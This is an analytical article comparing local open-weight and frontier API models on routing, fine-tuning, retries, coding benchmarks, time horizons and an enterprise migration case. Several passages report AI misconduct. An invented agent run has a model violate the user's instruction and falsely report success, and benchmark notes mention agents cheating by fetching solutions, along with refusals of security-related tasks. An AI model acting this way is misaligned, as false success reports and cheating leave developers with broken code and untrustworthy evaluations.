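The 88.7% figure counts a question as covered if at least one of the 20 or more local models answered it correctly. To achieve this in practice, a user would need a way to predict which model will be right, or to recognise the one correct answer among 20. Part of the gain also comes from luck. If 20 models guessed independently on a question with ten options, at least one would be right 88% of the time (1 − 0.9^20). Luck explains much less of the actual result, because real models do better than guessing and tend to make the same mistakes, but this way of counting doesn't distinguish lucky guesses from knowledge.

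Saad-Falcon and colleagues mention this selection effect when they explain why local models seem to beat cloud models on three of the four sets. The comparison is even more uneven than their explanation suggests. The cloud figure for each of those three sets equals the score of the single best closed model, whereas the local figure could combine results from different models on different questions.

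The paper also gives two values for local coverage of NaturalReasoning, 88.3% in a figure and 63.0% in a table, and doesn't explain the difference. The lower value can't be for the same group of models, because GPT-OSS-120B alone scored 64.9%.

The 71% is a better guide to what a single model can do, though GPT-OSS-120B is too big for most home computers. The study counted it as local because it has few active parameters, but ran it on a Mac with 128 GB of memory. GPT-OSS-20B, whose weights take about 10 GB at 4 bits, averaged 66.7% overall and scored 77.3% on chat.

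### Two years of improvement

The best local model's success rate rose from 23.2% in 2023 (Mixtral-8x7B) to 48.7% in 2024 (Llama-3.1-8B) and 71.3% in 2025 (GPT-OSS-120B). The hardware also grew, from a card with 24 GB of memory to one with 48 GB and then to the 128 GB Mac, but most of the rise didn't depend on the bigger machines. GPT-OSS-20B, which scored 66.7%, would have fitted on the 2023 card.

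The paper's title refers to accuracy divided by the chip's power draw. Mixtral's 23.2% at about 293 watts gives 0.0008 per watt, and GPT-OSS-120B's 71.3% at about 171 watts gives 0.0042, 5.3 times as much. Better models account for a factor of 3.1 and lower power draw for a factor of 1.7. A given model still runs less efficiently on local hardware. With the same Qwen3 models, NVIDIA's B200, a data-centre chip, achieved 1.4 times the Mac's accuracy per watt, even when it handled one query at a time. Data centres normally process many queries together, which cuts the energy per query much further.

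### What routing would save

A router is a program that decides which model gets each query. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated one handling a day's traffic of 80.2 million queries, choosing between four small models on a Mac and Qwen3-235B on a data-centre chip. A perfect router would keep 80.7% of the queries local, using 80.4% less energy and costing 73.8% less than sending everything to the large model. With a router that is right 80% of the time, the savings fall to 64.3% for energy and 59.0% for cost.

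Those last two numbers are exactly 80% of the perfect router's savings, which shows that the simulation sends every misrouted query to the large model. This wastes some money, but the user still gets the better answer. A real router also sends some hard questions to the small model, which can return wrong answers that nobody notices. The simulation leaves out these errors, so the claim that answer quality holds up is an assumption.

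The cloud model in the simulation was also open-weight and cost $0.22 per million input tokens, so the results don't show how much someone would save by leaving a closed frontier model. The paper acknowledges that the savings come mainly from using smaller models. A company could get much of the same benefit by running small models in a data centre.

### Jobs that a program can assign in advance

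Choosing a model is easier when software calls it for the same few jobs every day. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (2026) tested small models at five places where a working home-automation system calls a language model, for jobs that included working out what the user wants, operating devices and writing code. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 26B averaged 90.7%, slightly above the 89.6% of Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small API model. Choosing the best local model for each job raised the local score only to 91.8%. This gain of about one point is much smaller than the 17 points in the Stanford study, but a developer can obtain it in practice because they know which job each call is for.

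Only code generation separated the local models from the API models. On one kind of code, Gemma and Haiku both scored 33, while the larger Claude Sonnet 5 scored 100. A developer who looked only at the averages would miss this difference. Developers would do better to use the stronger model for that kind of code.

For a narrow job with plenty of past examples, a user can also train a small model further. Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, did this for relation extraction, which turns sentences into database entries. Given "Curie was born in Warsaw" with both names marked, the model has to choose a label such as "place of birth" from a fixed list. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported relations that are right) and recall (the share of real relations that the model finds):

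F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Qwen2.5-0.5B, the best model tested with under a billion parameters, averaged 0.83 across seven datasets of news, web and encyclopedia text. On the same datasets GPT-5.4 averaged 0.69 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.66. The Qwen model takes up about half a gigabyte at 4-bit precision, and training it took about 16 hours on one gaming graphics card.

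The frontier models had no task-specific training or worked examples. They received the list of labels and had to reproduce the right one exactly. The small model had trained on up to 200,000 labelled examples and saw two more in each prompt. Training explains its lead, since a tuned 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.82 without the two extra examples. RoBERTa, an older kind of language model that classifies text, also beat both frontier models after training. The lead was small on a set with five possible relations (0.99 against GPT-5.4's 0.93) and large on one with 268 (0.90 against 0.68), probably because a long list contains many near-synonyms and only the training data show which one the annotators preferred.

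Christou and Tsoumakas conclude that training on the task matters more than model size here, and say that small models aren't inherently stronger. They didn't train the frontier models or give them any examples, so the gap between equally prepared models is unknown. Their task is also easier than processing a real document, where the software must first find the names and decide which pairs to check. Tuned models can also be brittle. One 3-billion-parameter model scored zero because it began writing out its reasoning where the label should have been, and another scored 0.28 because it used labels from the wrong dataset. An insurer with years of coded claims could well replace an API model with a small tuned one, but a small office with 50 examples would probably do better with a general model.

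### Eight attempts instead of a bigger model

Because reading the weights limits a local machine's speed, a single user has computing power to spare. Several attempts at the same task can share each reading. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, describe the time for one step, in which every attempt gains a token, roughly as the time needed to read the weights or the time needed to calculate, whichever is longer. Only the second grows with the number of attempts:

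calculating time = 2 × attempts × parameters ÷ calculations per second

Generating several attempts at once adds little time as long as the computer spends longer reading the model from memory than doing the calculations. On one set of programming problems, eight attempts from a 7-billion-parameter model took 1.73 times as long as one.

Picking the right attempt is the harder part. When a task came with visible tests, the software ran every candidate program on them. Among the programs that passed, it chose the one the model had given the highest average probability per token. If none passed, it chose the most probable candidate overall. Separate hidden tests then determined whether the chosen program was correct.

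| Programming problems | 7B model, eight attempts | 32B model, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 89.4% | 85.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.5% | 27.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 62.7% | 56.6% |

The 7B model needed less than a quarter of the memory and finished 1.3 to 5.9 times as fast on NVIDIA's B200. It was also faster on two Apple laptop chips, even though it needed two to four attempts to match a single attempt from a 14B model.

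Repetition helps when a model can solve a task but doesn't do so every time. On BigCodeBench, the 7B model succeeded on about 48% of single attempts, and the program chosen from eight attempts was right 62.7% of the time. The gain wasn't larger partly because the model fails some tasks on every attempt and partly because the visible tests let some wrong programs through. If every task had the same 48% chance, eight independent attempts would almost always include a correct program. On LiveCodeBench, a harder set, 57% of the tasks still had no correct program after 500 attempts.

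Retries can also offset the loss from heavy quantisation. When Galanti and colleagues compressed Qwen3.6-27B to one bit per weight, its single-attempt success rate fell by 2 to 8 points. Two to four attempts made up the loss on all four sets, but on three of them this took longer than one attempt with the uncompressed model.

The paper tests only open-weight models and no frontier model. The 32B model got only one attempt and no help from the tests. Someone with enough memory could let a larger model retry too, and a 14B model with eight attempts beat the 7B model on every set. The result is mainly useful to people who don't have enough memory to run a larger model.

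Most office work doesn't come with tests. When the 7B model, compressed to 4 bits, had to write its own tests, it scored 53.5% on BigCodeBench after 50 attempts, compared with 67.9% with the supplied tests. Many correct and incorrect programs gave identical results on the tests it wrote. Generating several attempts and testing them should also work for office tasks that a program can check, such as an invoice whose lines must add up to the total. But a person would have to read all eight drafts of an email, which would probably cost more than one API call.

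### An assistant that a frontier model sets up

Personal assistants such as OpenClaw and Hermes Agent read mail, manage calendars, search the web and write code, normally using a frontier model. In *Personal AI, On Personal Devices*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2026) first replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with Qwen3.5-9B in OpenClaw and changed nothing else. The success rate fell from 96.0% to 62.3% on PinchBench, a set of 23 assistant tasks, and from 58.0% to 19.2% on GAIA, whose questions require web searches and several steps of reasoning.

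Much of the loss came from the software around the model. The assistant's prompts, tool descriptions and memory settings had all been written for a stronger model. OpenJarvis, the Stanford group's system, allows each of these to be changed separately. With new settings, the same 9-billion-parameter model scored 88.4% on PinchBench, recovering about three quarters of the loss, and 41.5% on GAIA, recovering somewhat over half.

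A frontier model can also look for better settings. It reads records of the local system's work, groups the failures by cause and proposes changes, which can include further training of the local model. OpenJarvis then tests each proposal on held-out examples. It keeps a change only if results improve on the targeted kind of failure and drop by no more than one percentage point on any other kind. The search stops after five rounds without progress. After that, the local model works without calling the frontier model, although web searches still go online.

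After this tuning, Qwen3.5-9B's average over eight benchmarks rose from 67.4% to 82.3%, close to the 83.5% of Claude Opus 4.6. The 82.3% combines results from different versions of the system, because the researchers tuned it separately for each benchmark. They did this with three different frontier models and reported the best of the three results. They didn't tune the settings for the cloud models in the same way. On GAIA, the tuned model reached 47.3%, well short of Opus's 62.0%.

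The paper's best-known figure, a gap of 3.2 points between local and cloud models, is for a different model, Qwen3.5-122B. It averaged 80.3% before any tuning by a frontier model. At the 8 bits per weight used in the test, it would take 122 GB, nearly all the memory of a 128 GB machine. Qwen3.5-35B, which is closer to what people run at home, averaged 77.1%. Its 55.7% on GAIA beat both the 122B model and the tuned 9B one. Those scores are for 16-bit weights, and a 4-bit copy would probably do slightly worse.

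These differences aren't precise to the decimal places reported, because the eight benchmarks contain only 508 tasks in total and one has just 15. On PinchBench, all three cloud models and several local ones scored 100%, so it can't distinguish between them. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute some surprisingly low cloud scores to tools they hadn't fully connected in their test software, so the real gap could be wider.

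The savings depend on whether a user already owns the hardware. According to the paper, the local system costs about 800 times less in API calls, not counting hardware or electricity. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $0.009 per query, or 90 cents a day for someone who makes 100 queries. At that rate, one round of tuning, which cost $15.60 per benchmark, pays for itself in about 17 days, while the $3,499 Mac that the paper lists for the 122B model would take more than ten years. Tuning also sends records of the user's work to the frontier model's provider, after software removes sensitive details. A larger local model could do the tuning instead, but the paper doesn't test how well that works.

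### Long documents and many steps

None of these experiments covers long documents such as a 60-page contract or a year of correspondence, which are routine in many offices. The Stanford study dropped every prompt that was longer than 32,000 characters, roughly 5,000 words, or not in English. Relation extraction works on short passages, and the programming problems fit in one prompt.

A gap in accuracy that hardly matters for single questions can decide whether a job with many steps succeeds. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it finishes 20 steps correctly only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes all 20 correctly 82% of the time.

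*Intelligence per Watt* includes an appendix that reports results on 165 GAIA questions and 80 command-line tasks. MiniMax-M2.5, a large open-weight model, solved 37.5% of the command-line tasks when compressed to run on a Mac and 39.7% on a data-centre server. On GAIA it scored 14.2% and 16.4% respectively, so moving it to local hardware lowered both scores by about two points. Qwen3-30B, a small local model, scored only 6.4% on GAIA. The appendix includes no closed models, so its results don't show how far local models trail frontier models on these tasks.

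Newer small models do better, but their success rate still drops quickly as tasks get harder. *Blind Spots* (2026) tested them on two sets of command-line tasks. Qwen3.5-9B solved 42.0% of the easier set and 21.6% of the harder one. The paper also ran tasks repeatedly to separate those a small model solves only some of the time, which may need only another attempt and a way to check the result, from those it never solves, which need a stronger model.

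## Coding tests of local models against API models

Local models are better suited to coding than to most office work, because a project's tests can catch many of their mistakes. On older coding benchmarks, the best large open-weight models match closed ones, and the best model that fits on one graphics card is 10 to 16 points behind. The gaps are usually wider on newer and longer tasks, and running a model at home adds other problems.

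### What the benchmarks ask a model to do

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects on GitHub. For each one, the model gets the report or request and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve it. The change is then checked with hidden tests. Tests that failed before the original fix must now pass, and tests that already passed must still pass. SWE-bench Pro works the same way, but the changes are larger, often involve several files, and come from projects in several languages.

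Terminal-Bench gives the model a command line on an isolated computer and a job such as building an old program or configuring a server. A script then checks whether the computer is in the right state, regardless of the steps the model took.

These benchmarks give no credit for a nearly correct fix and don't measure whether the code is readable. They also become outdated quickly. According to CodingFleet, OpenAI considers SWE-bench Verified contaminated, meaning that models have probably seen some of the answers in training. Terminal-Bench went from version 2.1 to 4.1 within months, and scores from different versions are not comparable. In August, Claude Opus 5 had the top score on version 3.0 with 43.5%, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, while the leading models were scoring between 80 and 90% on version 2.1.

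### Scores for frontier, large open-weight and small local models

Most published scores come from the companies that make the models. R&D World (2026) collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's own figures in June. Alibaba's Qwen team published one comparison alongside its large model Qwen3.8-Max in August, and another alongside the 27-billion-parameter version. The investor Tomasz Tunguz took scores for two older Qwen models from public leaderboards. The one independent evaluator in the table below is Vals AI, which tests models itself and published its results as *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) in September.

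| Group | Model and date of scores | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 95.0 | 80.0 | 84.3 | Anthropic |
| Frontier | Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026 | 88.6 | 69.2 | 82.7 | Anthropic |
| Frontier | GPT-5.5, June 2026 | – | 58.6 | 83.4 | OpenAI |
| Frontier | GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | – | 64.6 | 88.8 | Listed by Alibaba |
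| Frontier | Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | – | – | 85.0 | Vals AI |
| Large open-weight | Qwen3.8-Max, August 2026 | – | 67.7 | 86.6 | Alibaba |
| Large open-weight | Kimi K3, September 2026 | – | – | 88.3 | Moonshot, cited by Mozilla |
| Small local | Qwen3.8-27B, August 2026 | – | 61.7 (corrected tasks) | 73.0 | Alibaba |
| Small local | Qwen3.6-27B, June and August 2026 | 77.2 | 53.5 (corrected tasks) | 63.4 | Leaderboards and Alibaba |
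| Small local | Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, June 2026 | 73.4 | – | – | Leaderboards |

In the SWE-bench Pro column, a model for a home graphics card scores higher than GPT-5.5, but the two scores are not directly comparable. Alibaba corrected tasks it considered faulty before testing its small models, and it ran them in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. OpenAI reported GPT-5.5's score itself, before those corrections. Anthropic also used its own software to test Fable 5 on this benchmark, so Tech Jacks Solutions' *Claude Fable 5's SWE-Bench Pro Score Is Contested* treats the result as unconfirmed. Vals AI did confirm Fable 5's 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified.

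The companies' figures for the same model also differ by a point or two. Alibaba lists Opus 4.8 at 84.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Anthropic reports 82.7. Each task on that benchmark is worth 1.1 points, so Kimi K3's half-point deficit against GPT-5.6 Sol is less than one task.

Refusals lower some frontier scores. Fable 5.1 refuses some requests that touch on security or biology, so Vals AI let older Claude models take over in those cases, which happened in 23 of 267 Terminal-Bench runs. If those runs count as failures, the score drops from 85.0% to 79.0%. On SRE Bench, the older models were used on 195 of 262 tasks, and the score without them falls from 22.9% to 10.7%. This hardly matters for most routine coding, but a developer whose daily work resembles hacking may often be using an older model than the one they chose.

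### Where the gap widens

Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol score almost the same on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks that the Terminal-Bench team built with working scientists, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 22.4% and Kimi K3 only 7.1%. Low scores alone don't explain the wider gap, since GPT-5.6 Sol's odds of success were about 1.05 times Kimi's on the first benchmark and 3.8 times on the second. The tests also differed in that Moonshot ran Kimi on the first, while the benchmark's own team ran it on the second, and the scientific tasks require knowledge that most coding doesn't. GLM-5.3, another large open-weight model, scored 8.1% on the scientific tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, which many developers had used for their daily work a few months earlier, scored only 10.5%, so a poor score on this test doesn't make a model useless for ordinary jobs.

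Alibaba's own tables show a similar pattern in software engineering. Qwen3.8-Max scored two points higher than Claude Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. It trailed Fable 5 by 56.6 to 70.0 on DeepSWE 1.1, a newer software engineering test, and by 73.5 to 88.8 on FrontierSWE, which uses real engineering tickets. The small Qwen3.8-27B trailed Fable 5 by 12 points on Terminal-Bench and 28 on DeepSWE.

| Model (Alibaba's figures, August 2026) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSWE 1.1 |
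|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8 | 73.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 84.6 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.6 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 86.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.0 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 63.4 | 13.3 |

But a small model's score can also rise very quickly. The DeepSWE score more than tripled between Qwen3.6-27B, released in April, and Qwen3.8-27B, released in August. Judged by the April score, small local models would have seemed hopeless at this kind of work. Part of the rise may come from training towards such tests, since the Terminal-Bench score improved much less.

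The newest results for large models are close at the top. Moonshot's Kimi blog reported in October that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot published these numbers itself. On Agent Arena, which ranks agents by how they do on people's real tasks, the model placed thirteenth overall, though first among open-weight models. The ranking draws on signs such as users confirming success, complaining or correcting the agent, and on errors in the commands it runs, according to 问舟 (2026) in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. It covers office work and chat as well as coding, so the lower rank doesn't directly contradict the Terminal-Bench result, but twelve models rank ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro there and only one does in Moonshot's Terminal-Bench chart.

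The latest small model is Qwen4-35B-A3B, released on 4 December. It beat Qwen3.8-27B on 10 of 12 published tests, including Terminal-Bench 4.1, according to 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026). Artificial Analysis scored it at 25 on its Intelligence Index, compared with 20 for Qwen3.8-27B and 28 for GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI API model well below the company's best. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gave the 27B model 52 on an earlier version of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists Terminal-Bench 2.1 as a legacy test and uses harder ones in its place. The 27B model's lower score doesn't make it less useful for tasks like those in the old tests, but it is a better estimate of how close the model comes to parity on hard work.

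### How long a task the model can finish

Benchmark percentages are hard to apply to a developer's own work. METR, a non-profit group that measures what AI agents can do, uses task length instead. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people first do more than a hundred software tasks, which gives each task a length in human time. A model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

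probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need. When the model finishes such a task, it usually does so much faster.

The most recent open-weight model on METR's list of updates, which runs to May 2026, is Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, added in November 2025. According to a comment under *How far behind are open models*, its time horizon is 58 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%. That is about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out more than eight months earlier. METR's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models found a similar lag, with DeepSeek models from mid-2025 about as capable as frontier models from late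 2024.

Those two horizons make *k* almost exactly 1 for Kimi K2 Thinking, so its chance of success is simply *h* ÷ (*h* + *t*). GPT-5, released three months before it, had a horizon of 137 minutes. If GPT-5's curve has the same steepness, the two models compare as follows:

| Time the task takes a person | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 92% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 49% | 70% |
| 4 hours | 19% | 36% |

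The difference is 4 points on a five-minute edit and 21 points on an hour-long task. Even on the short edit, Kimi fails about twice as often, which matters if someone has to find and repair each failure.

Mozilla's report estimates that open-weight models have since come closer. It fitted trends to METR's data and found that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight ones, and that their horizon doubled every 5.5 months. The lag follows from those two numbers:

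lag = 5.5 months × log₂(1.74) = 4.4 months

The recent open-weight figures behind this estimate probably rest partly on Epoch AI's benchmark index, because METR had published no newer result for an open-weight model by May and Mozilla names Epoch as another source. If so, the estimate mostly repeats Epoch's four-month lag in another unit. Mozilla also estimates that open-weight horizons double every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in under a year, but they have appeared to be catching up before and did not.

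A 50% horizon is the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time, so Mozilla is wrong to summarize its result as showing that either kind of model can do a task of under eight hours and neither can do one of more than twelve. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and a model behind it by Mozilla's ratio would have one of about 7. By the same formula, they would finish an eight-hour task about 60% and 46% of the time, respectively. Both would finish a 15-minute task at least 96% of the time, so the lag should matter least for the short jobs that make up routine work. Measurements on long tasks are also uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to only 31, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

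louismegatron, in *louismegatron's shortform*, argues that running a cheaper Chinese model twice could close the gap. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds half the time would succeed 75% of the time with two. But on tasks close to its horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks are coin flips, a second attempt raises the overall success rate from 50% only to 58%.

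Unlike most paid work, METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. AI agents do substantially worse when people judge the result as a whole. METR has published no time horizon for any of 2026's small local models, so the only evidence for those models is benchmark scores and tests that people run themselves.

### Tests on personal hardware

Raschka recommends two quick checks before using a local model for coding. One is a speed check, which tests whether speed and memory use stay acceptable on prompts of 1,000 to 50,000 words. Qwen3.6 35B-A3B and North Mini Code, a model of similar size from the Canadian company Cohere, both stayed fast enough and used up to 30 GB of memory with the longest prompts.

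The second check is the five-question test that includes the import error. For each question, the model must write its next action as a tool call, which is a structured request for its harness to open a file, edit it or run a command. The test doesn't carry out the call.

| Question | Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | North Mini Code | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a bug with empty input | Passed | Edited a file instead of answering | Edited a file instead of answering |
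| Review code for a security hole | Passed | Passed | Asked for clarification |
| Make a small edit to a file path | Left out required content | Wrote a malformed tool call | Chose the wrong file |
| Find the cause of an import error | Asked for clarification | Asked for clarification | Asked for clarification |
| Explain a bug with shared data | Passed | Edited a file instead of answering | Edited a file instead of answering |
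| Total | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Raschka concludes that Qwen3.6 understands bugs but is less reliable at deciding what to do first, and that Gemma 4 E2B, a much smaller model, is suitable only for narrow tasks. All three models gave the same wrong answer on the import error, so that question may have been unclear.

Five questions are too few to rank the two larger models. A model that succeeds half the time will pass three or more of the five in half of such tests, and one or none in 19% of them, so Qwen3.6 and North Mini Code could be equally good. Gemma's zero is stronger evidence, because even a model that succeeds 45% of the time would score zero in only one in 20 such tests. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from an 80% one would take about 80 tasks per model.

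Raschka's next test supports this. He had the models solve five small coding problems from start to finish in a real harness. North Mini Code, which had passed one question in the earlier check, solved four of the five, the same as Qwen3.6. In a harness, a model that starts editing too early can still fix the bug, and one that writes a malformed call gets the error back and can try again.

SvelteBench is a far larger comparison, with results for 286 models by December 2026, 50 of them run locally. The tasks are short pieces of code in Svelte, a framework for building web pages. Thirty-nine models got everything right, including Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model small enough for a home graphics card once compressed. Google ran Gemma on its own servers, though, so its score doesn't include any loss from compression. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.9% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 97.8%. Scores move in steps of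 1.1 points, which fits 90 attempts per model, so these differences amount to one or two failed attempts. The benchmark can no longer separate a good small model from a frontier one on short, clearly specified tasks.

Differences between the models are clearer when they work on an existing system. In *ハーネス（OpenCode）＋ローカルLLM ７モデル比較で Qwen3.8-Flash-Next が満点！*, nabe2030 tested seven local models in September on a real job from a home network, designing a database that catalogues the files on a server. The models had to log in to the server, understand existing scripts and follow a set of constraints. All had the same harness and instructions. Only Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has over 100 billion parameters and needs more memory than most home computers have, got full marks. This test was also small, with three tasks per model, and included no API model.

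Larger home-made tests can themselves have bugs. Over ten days in spring 2026, a developer who writes as arknill built three test programs with 254 to 290 tests each to compare Claude Code with local Qwen models, and found more bugs in the test programs than in the models. When a local model seems to fail a third of the time, the cause may be how the test program reads its answers.

A model can also produce a working program but miss an instruction. *Qwen 3.6 27B is the sweet spot for local development* (Migdał, 2026) compares both sizes of Qwen3.6 on a request for a minesweeper game with hexagonal cells, built as a standard software package. The 27B model did it correctly on the first attempt. The 35B-A3B model was several times faster but produced a single web page instead of the package. A test that checked only whether the game worked would not have caught the difference.

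### How a small mistake ruins a run

The following run is invented, but local models have made each kind of mistake in it. It starts with an import error like the one described earlier, except that the developer has also deleted the function's old file. The developer asks a local model to fix the imports without restoring it. The computer's 24 GB graphics card has room for 64,000 tokens of context. The harness's instructions, the request and the first error message take up 20,000 of them.

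The model should open one of the two files named in the error, but it gets the path slightly wrong, as Gemma did in Raschka's check, and the harness returns an error saying that no such file exists. A better model would recover by listing the folder and finding the right name. This model instead runs the whole test suite for more information, which adds 11,000 tokens of output, nearly all of it about tests that passed, and then tries the same wrong path again.

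The text that the model is continuing now contains a failed call followed by a test run, and each repetition of this pattern makes another more likely. Alibaba's Qwen team acknowledges in the notes published with Qwen3.8-27B that the model can fall into endless repetition. The team suggests a presence penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens it has already written, but warns that a high value can make it mix languages and perform slightly worse. The penalty is harder to use for code, since a program has to repeat the same names.

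After four test runs the context is full (20,000 + 4 × 11,000 = 64,000), so the harness replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary. The summary includes the import error but leaves out the request not to restore the old file. The model then recreates the old file with a copy of the function in it. All the tests pass, and the model reports that it has finished.

This run scores zero on a benchmark with a hidden test for the deleted file. In a real project the failure is worse because the run appears to have succeeded. The code now has two copies of the same function, and the next person to fix a bug in that function may change only one copy.

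A frontier model would probably have got past the first error, and the million-token context windows of the leading API models would have left more room to recover. But a better harness could have prevented much of the damage with the same model. It could block an exact repeat of a call that has just failed, show only the tests that failed, and leave the developer's request out of what it summarises. Raschka likewise suggests that limiting the model's actions, adding retries and supplying more information about the project could make Qwen3.6 quite usable.

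Lowering the model's reasoning setting doesn't reliably save time either. According to the Qwen notes, it makes individual replies faster, but in long tasks it can cause more failures and retries, and so take longer overall.

### What the harness changes

Raschka ran the same five coding problems in three harnesses. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 solved four in the company's own harness, Qwen-Code. It did better in OpenAI's Codex and solved all five in Anthropic's Claude Code. The small Gemma model failed most of the problems in Qwen-Code but did reasonably well in Claude Code. These results go against NVIDIA's finding that a small Qwen model codes best in Qwen-Code, although for Qwen3.6 the difference is a single task.

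The harness had a much clearer effect on token use. Claude Code used the most tokens, about twice as many as Codex, which used the fewest. Token use differed little between models that could solve the tasks. Most of the extra tokens were input. In one Claude Code run, the model read about 578,000 tokens over 25 turns and wrote only 4,500, because the harness kept resending earlier messages, command results and file contents.

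Subscription users may never notice this, but it can determine how long a job takes on a home computer. At the speeds Bartlett measured with a 27-billion-parameter model on a home graphics card, reading 578,000 tokens would take over six minutes and writing 4,500 would take under two. But the software can reuse the key-value cache for text that hasn't changed since the last turn, which removes much of the reading time. Most of that saving is lost when a harness rewrites the start of the conversation, as in the invented run above.

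Harnesses also affect comparisons between API models, so each entry in Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* is a combination of a model and a harness. The company gives each combination three attempts at each of 322 tasks, which cover software engineering, command-line work and technical questions about code. It scores an attempt as zero if the agent cheats, for example by finding the solution online. On one benchmark, Alibaba similarly blocked the commands that would have let a model download the project it was supposed to write.

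### What quantisation costs

SvelteBench has one of the few direct comparisons between a compressed model and its original on coding tasks. Inkling-2-Mini scored 97.8% on its developer's servers and 94.4% as a roughly 4-bit copy on a home computer. The compressed copy had three more failures in about 90 attempts, which could be chance. A loss of a few points would fit MiniMax-M2.5's two-point drop on command-line tasks. Migdał's rule of thumb is that 8-bit compression loses almost no quality and that losses grow with fewer bits.

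Short tasks are also a lenient test of compression. If a compressed model picks a worse token slightly more often, it has fewer chances to go wrong in a 30-line answer than in a 25-turn agent run. None of these results shows how much a 4-bit copy of a small model loses on a test like DeepSWE.

Microsoft describes its 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B using the scores that Alibaba published for the original model, including 73.0 on Terminal-Bench and 42.2 on DeepSWE. Alibaba ran DeepSWE with a context window of 256,000 tokens, but Microsoft's version has room for only 64,000 on a 24 GB card. Microsoft compresses the key-value cache as well as the weights, which could reduce accuracy further.

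The original Qwen3.8-27B was also allowed to reason at length, and it generated 160 million tokens on Artificial Analysis' index, almost four times the median for comparable models. For agent tasks, Alibaba recommends allowing up to 262,144 tokens of reasoning, which would take nearly two and a half hours at 30 tokens a second. Neither company has published a score for a compressed copy with a quarter of the context and its reasoning cut short to get answers sooner.

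## Defects and costs when a developer moved from an API to company hardware

Benchmarks end when the model submits its answer, so they don't measure the repair work that follows. A developer at Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, recorded that work for eight weeks, using a frontier model for the first four and a large open-weight model on company hardware for the rest. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports that repairs rose from 46% to 75% of the developer's saved changes. The move cut total costs by 40% or raised them by 44%, depending on how the company charged for its GPUs.

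### Eight weeks on one codebase

The developer, who is also the paper's first author, worked on the same production system before and after the switch, a platform for AI services, written mostly in Python and TypeScript. From 11 May to 7 June 2026, the developer used Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. From 8 June to 5 July, the developer used GLM-5.1 and then GLM-5.2 in Opencode, an open-source harness. Pegatron ran 4-bit copies of the GLM models on four NVIDIA B200 data-centre GPUs. GLM-5.2 scored only 5 to 7 points below Opus 4.8 on the two benchmarks that the paper cites.

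Programmers save their work as commits, each of which is a set of changes with a short message. The paper measures quality by the share of commits that repair something:

Fix Commit Ratio = repair commits ÷ all commits

A commit counts as a repair if its message contains "fix", "bug", "issue", "patch" or "correct". By this measure, 113 of 246 commits with Opus (45.9%) and 275 of 367 with GLM (74.9%) were repairs. The amount of new code, excluding documentation, was similar: about 76,000 lines with Opus and 80,000 with GLM.

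In one typical fault, GLM wrote code to contact a service inside the company's network, but the code used the system's proxy settings. The traffic went out through an external proxy and the connection failed. Nobody could see the fault until the program ran. Logic errors were the largest group in both periods, with 61 repairs under Opus and 196 under GLM. Repairs for misused libraries and internal functions rose from 3 to 29, and repairs for syntax and type errors rose from 2 to 20.

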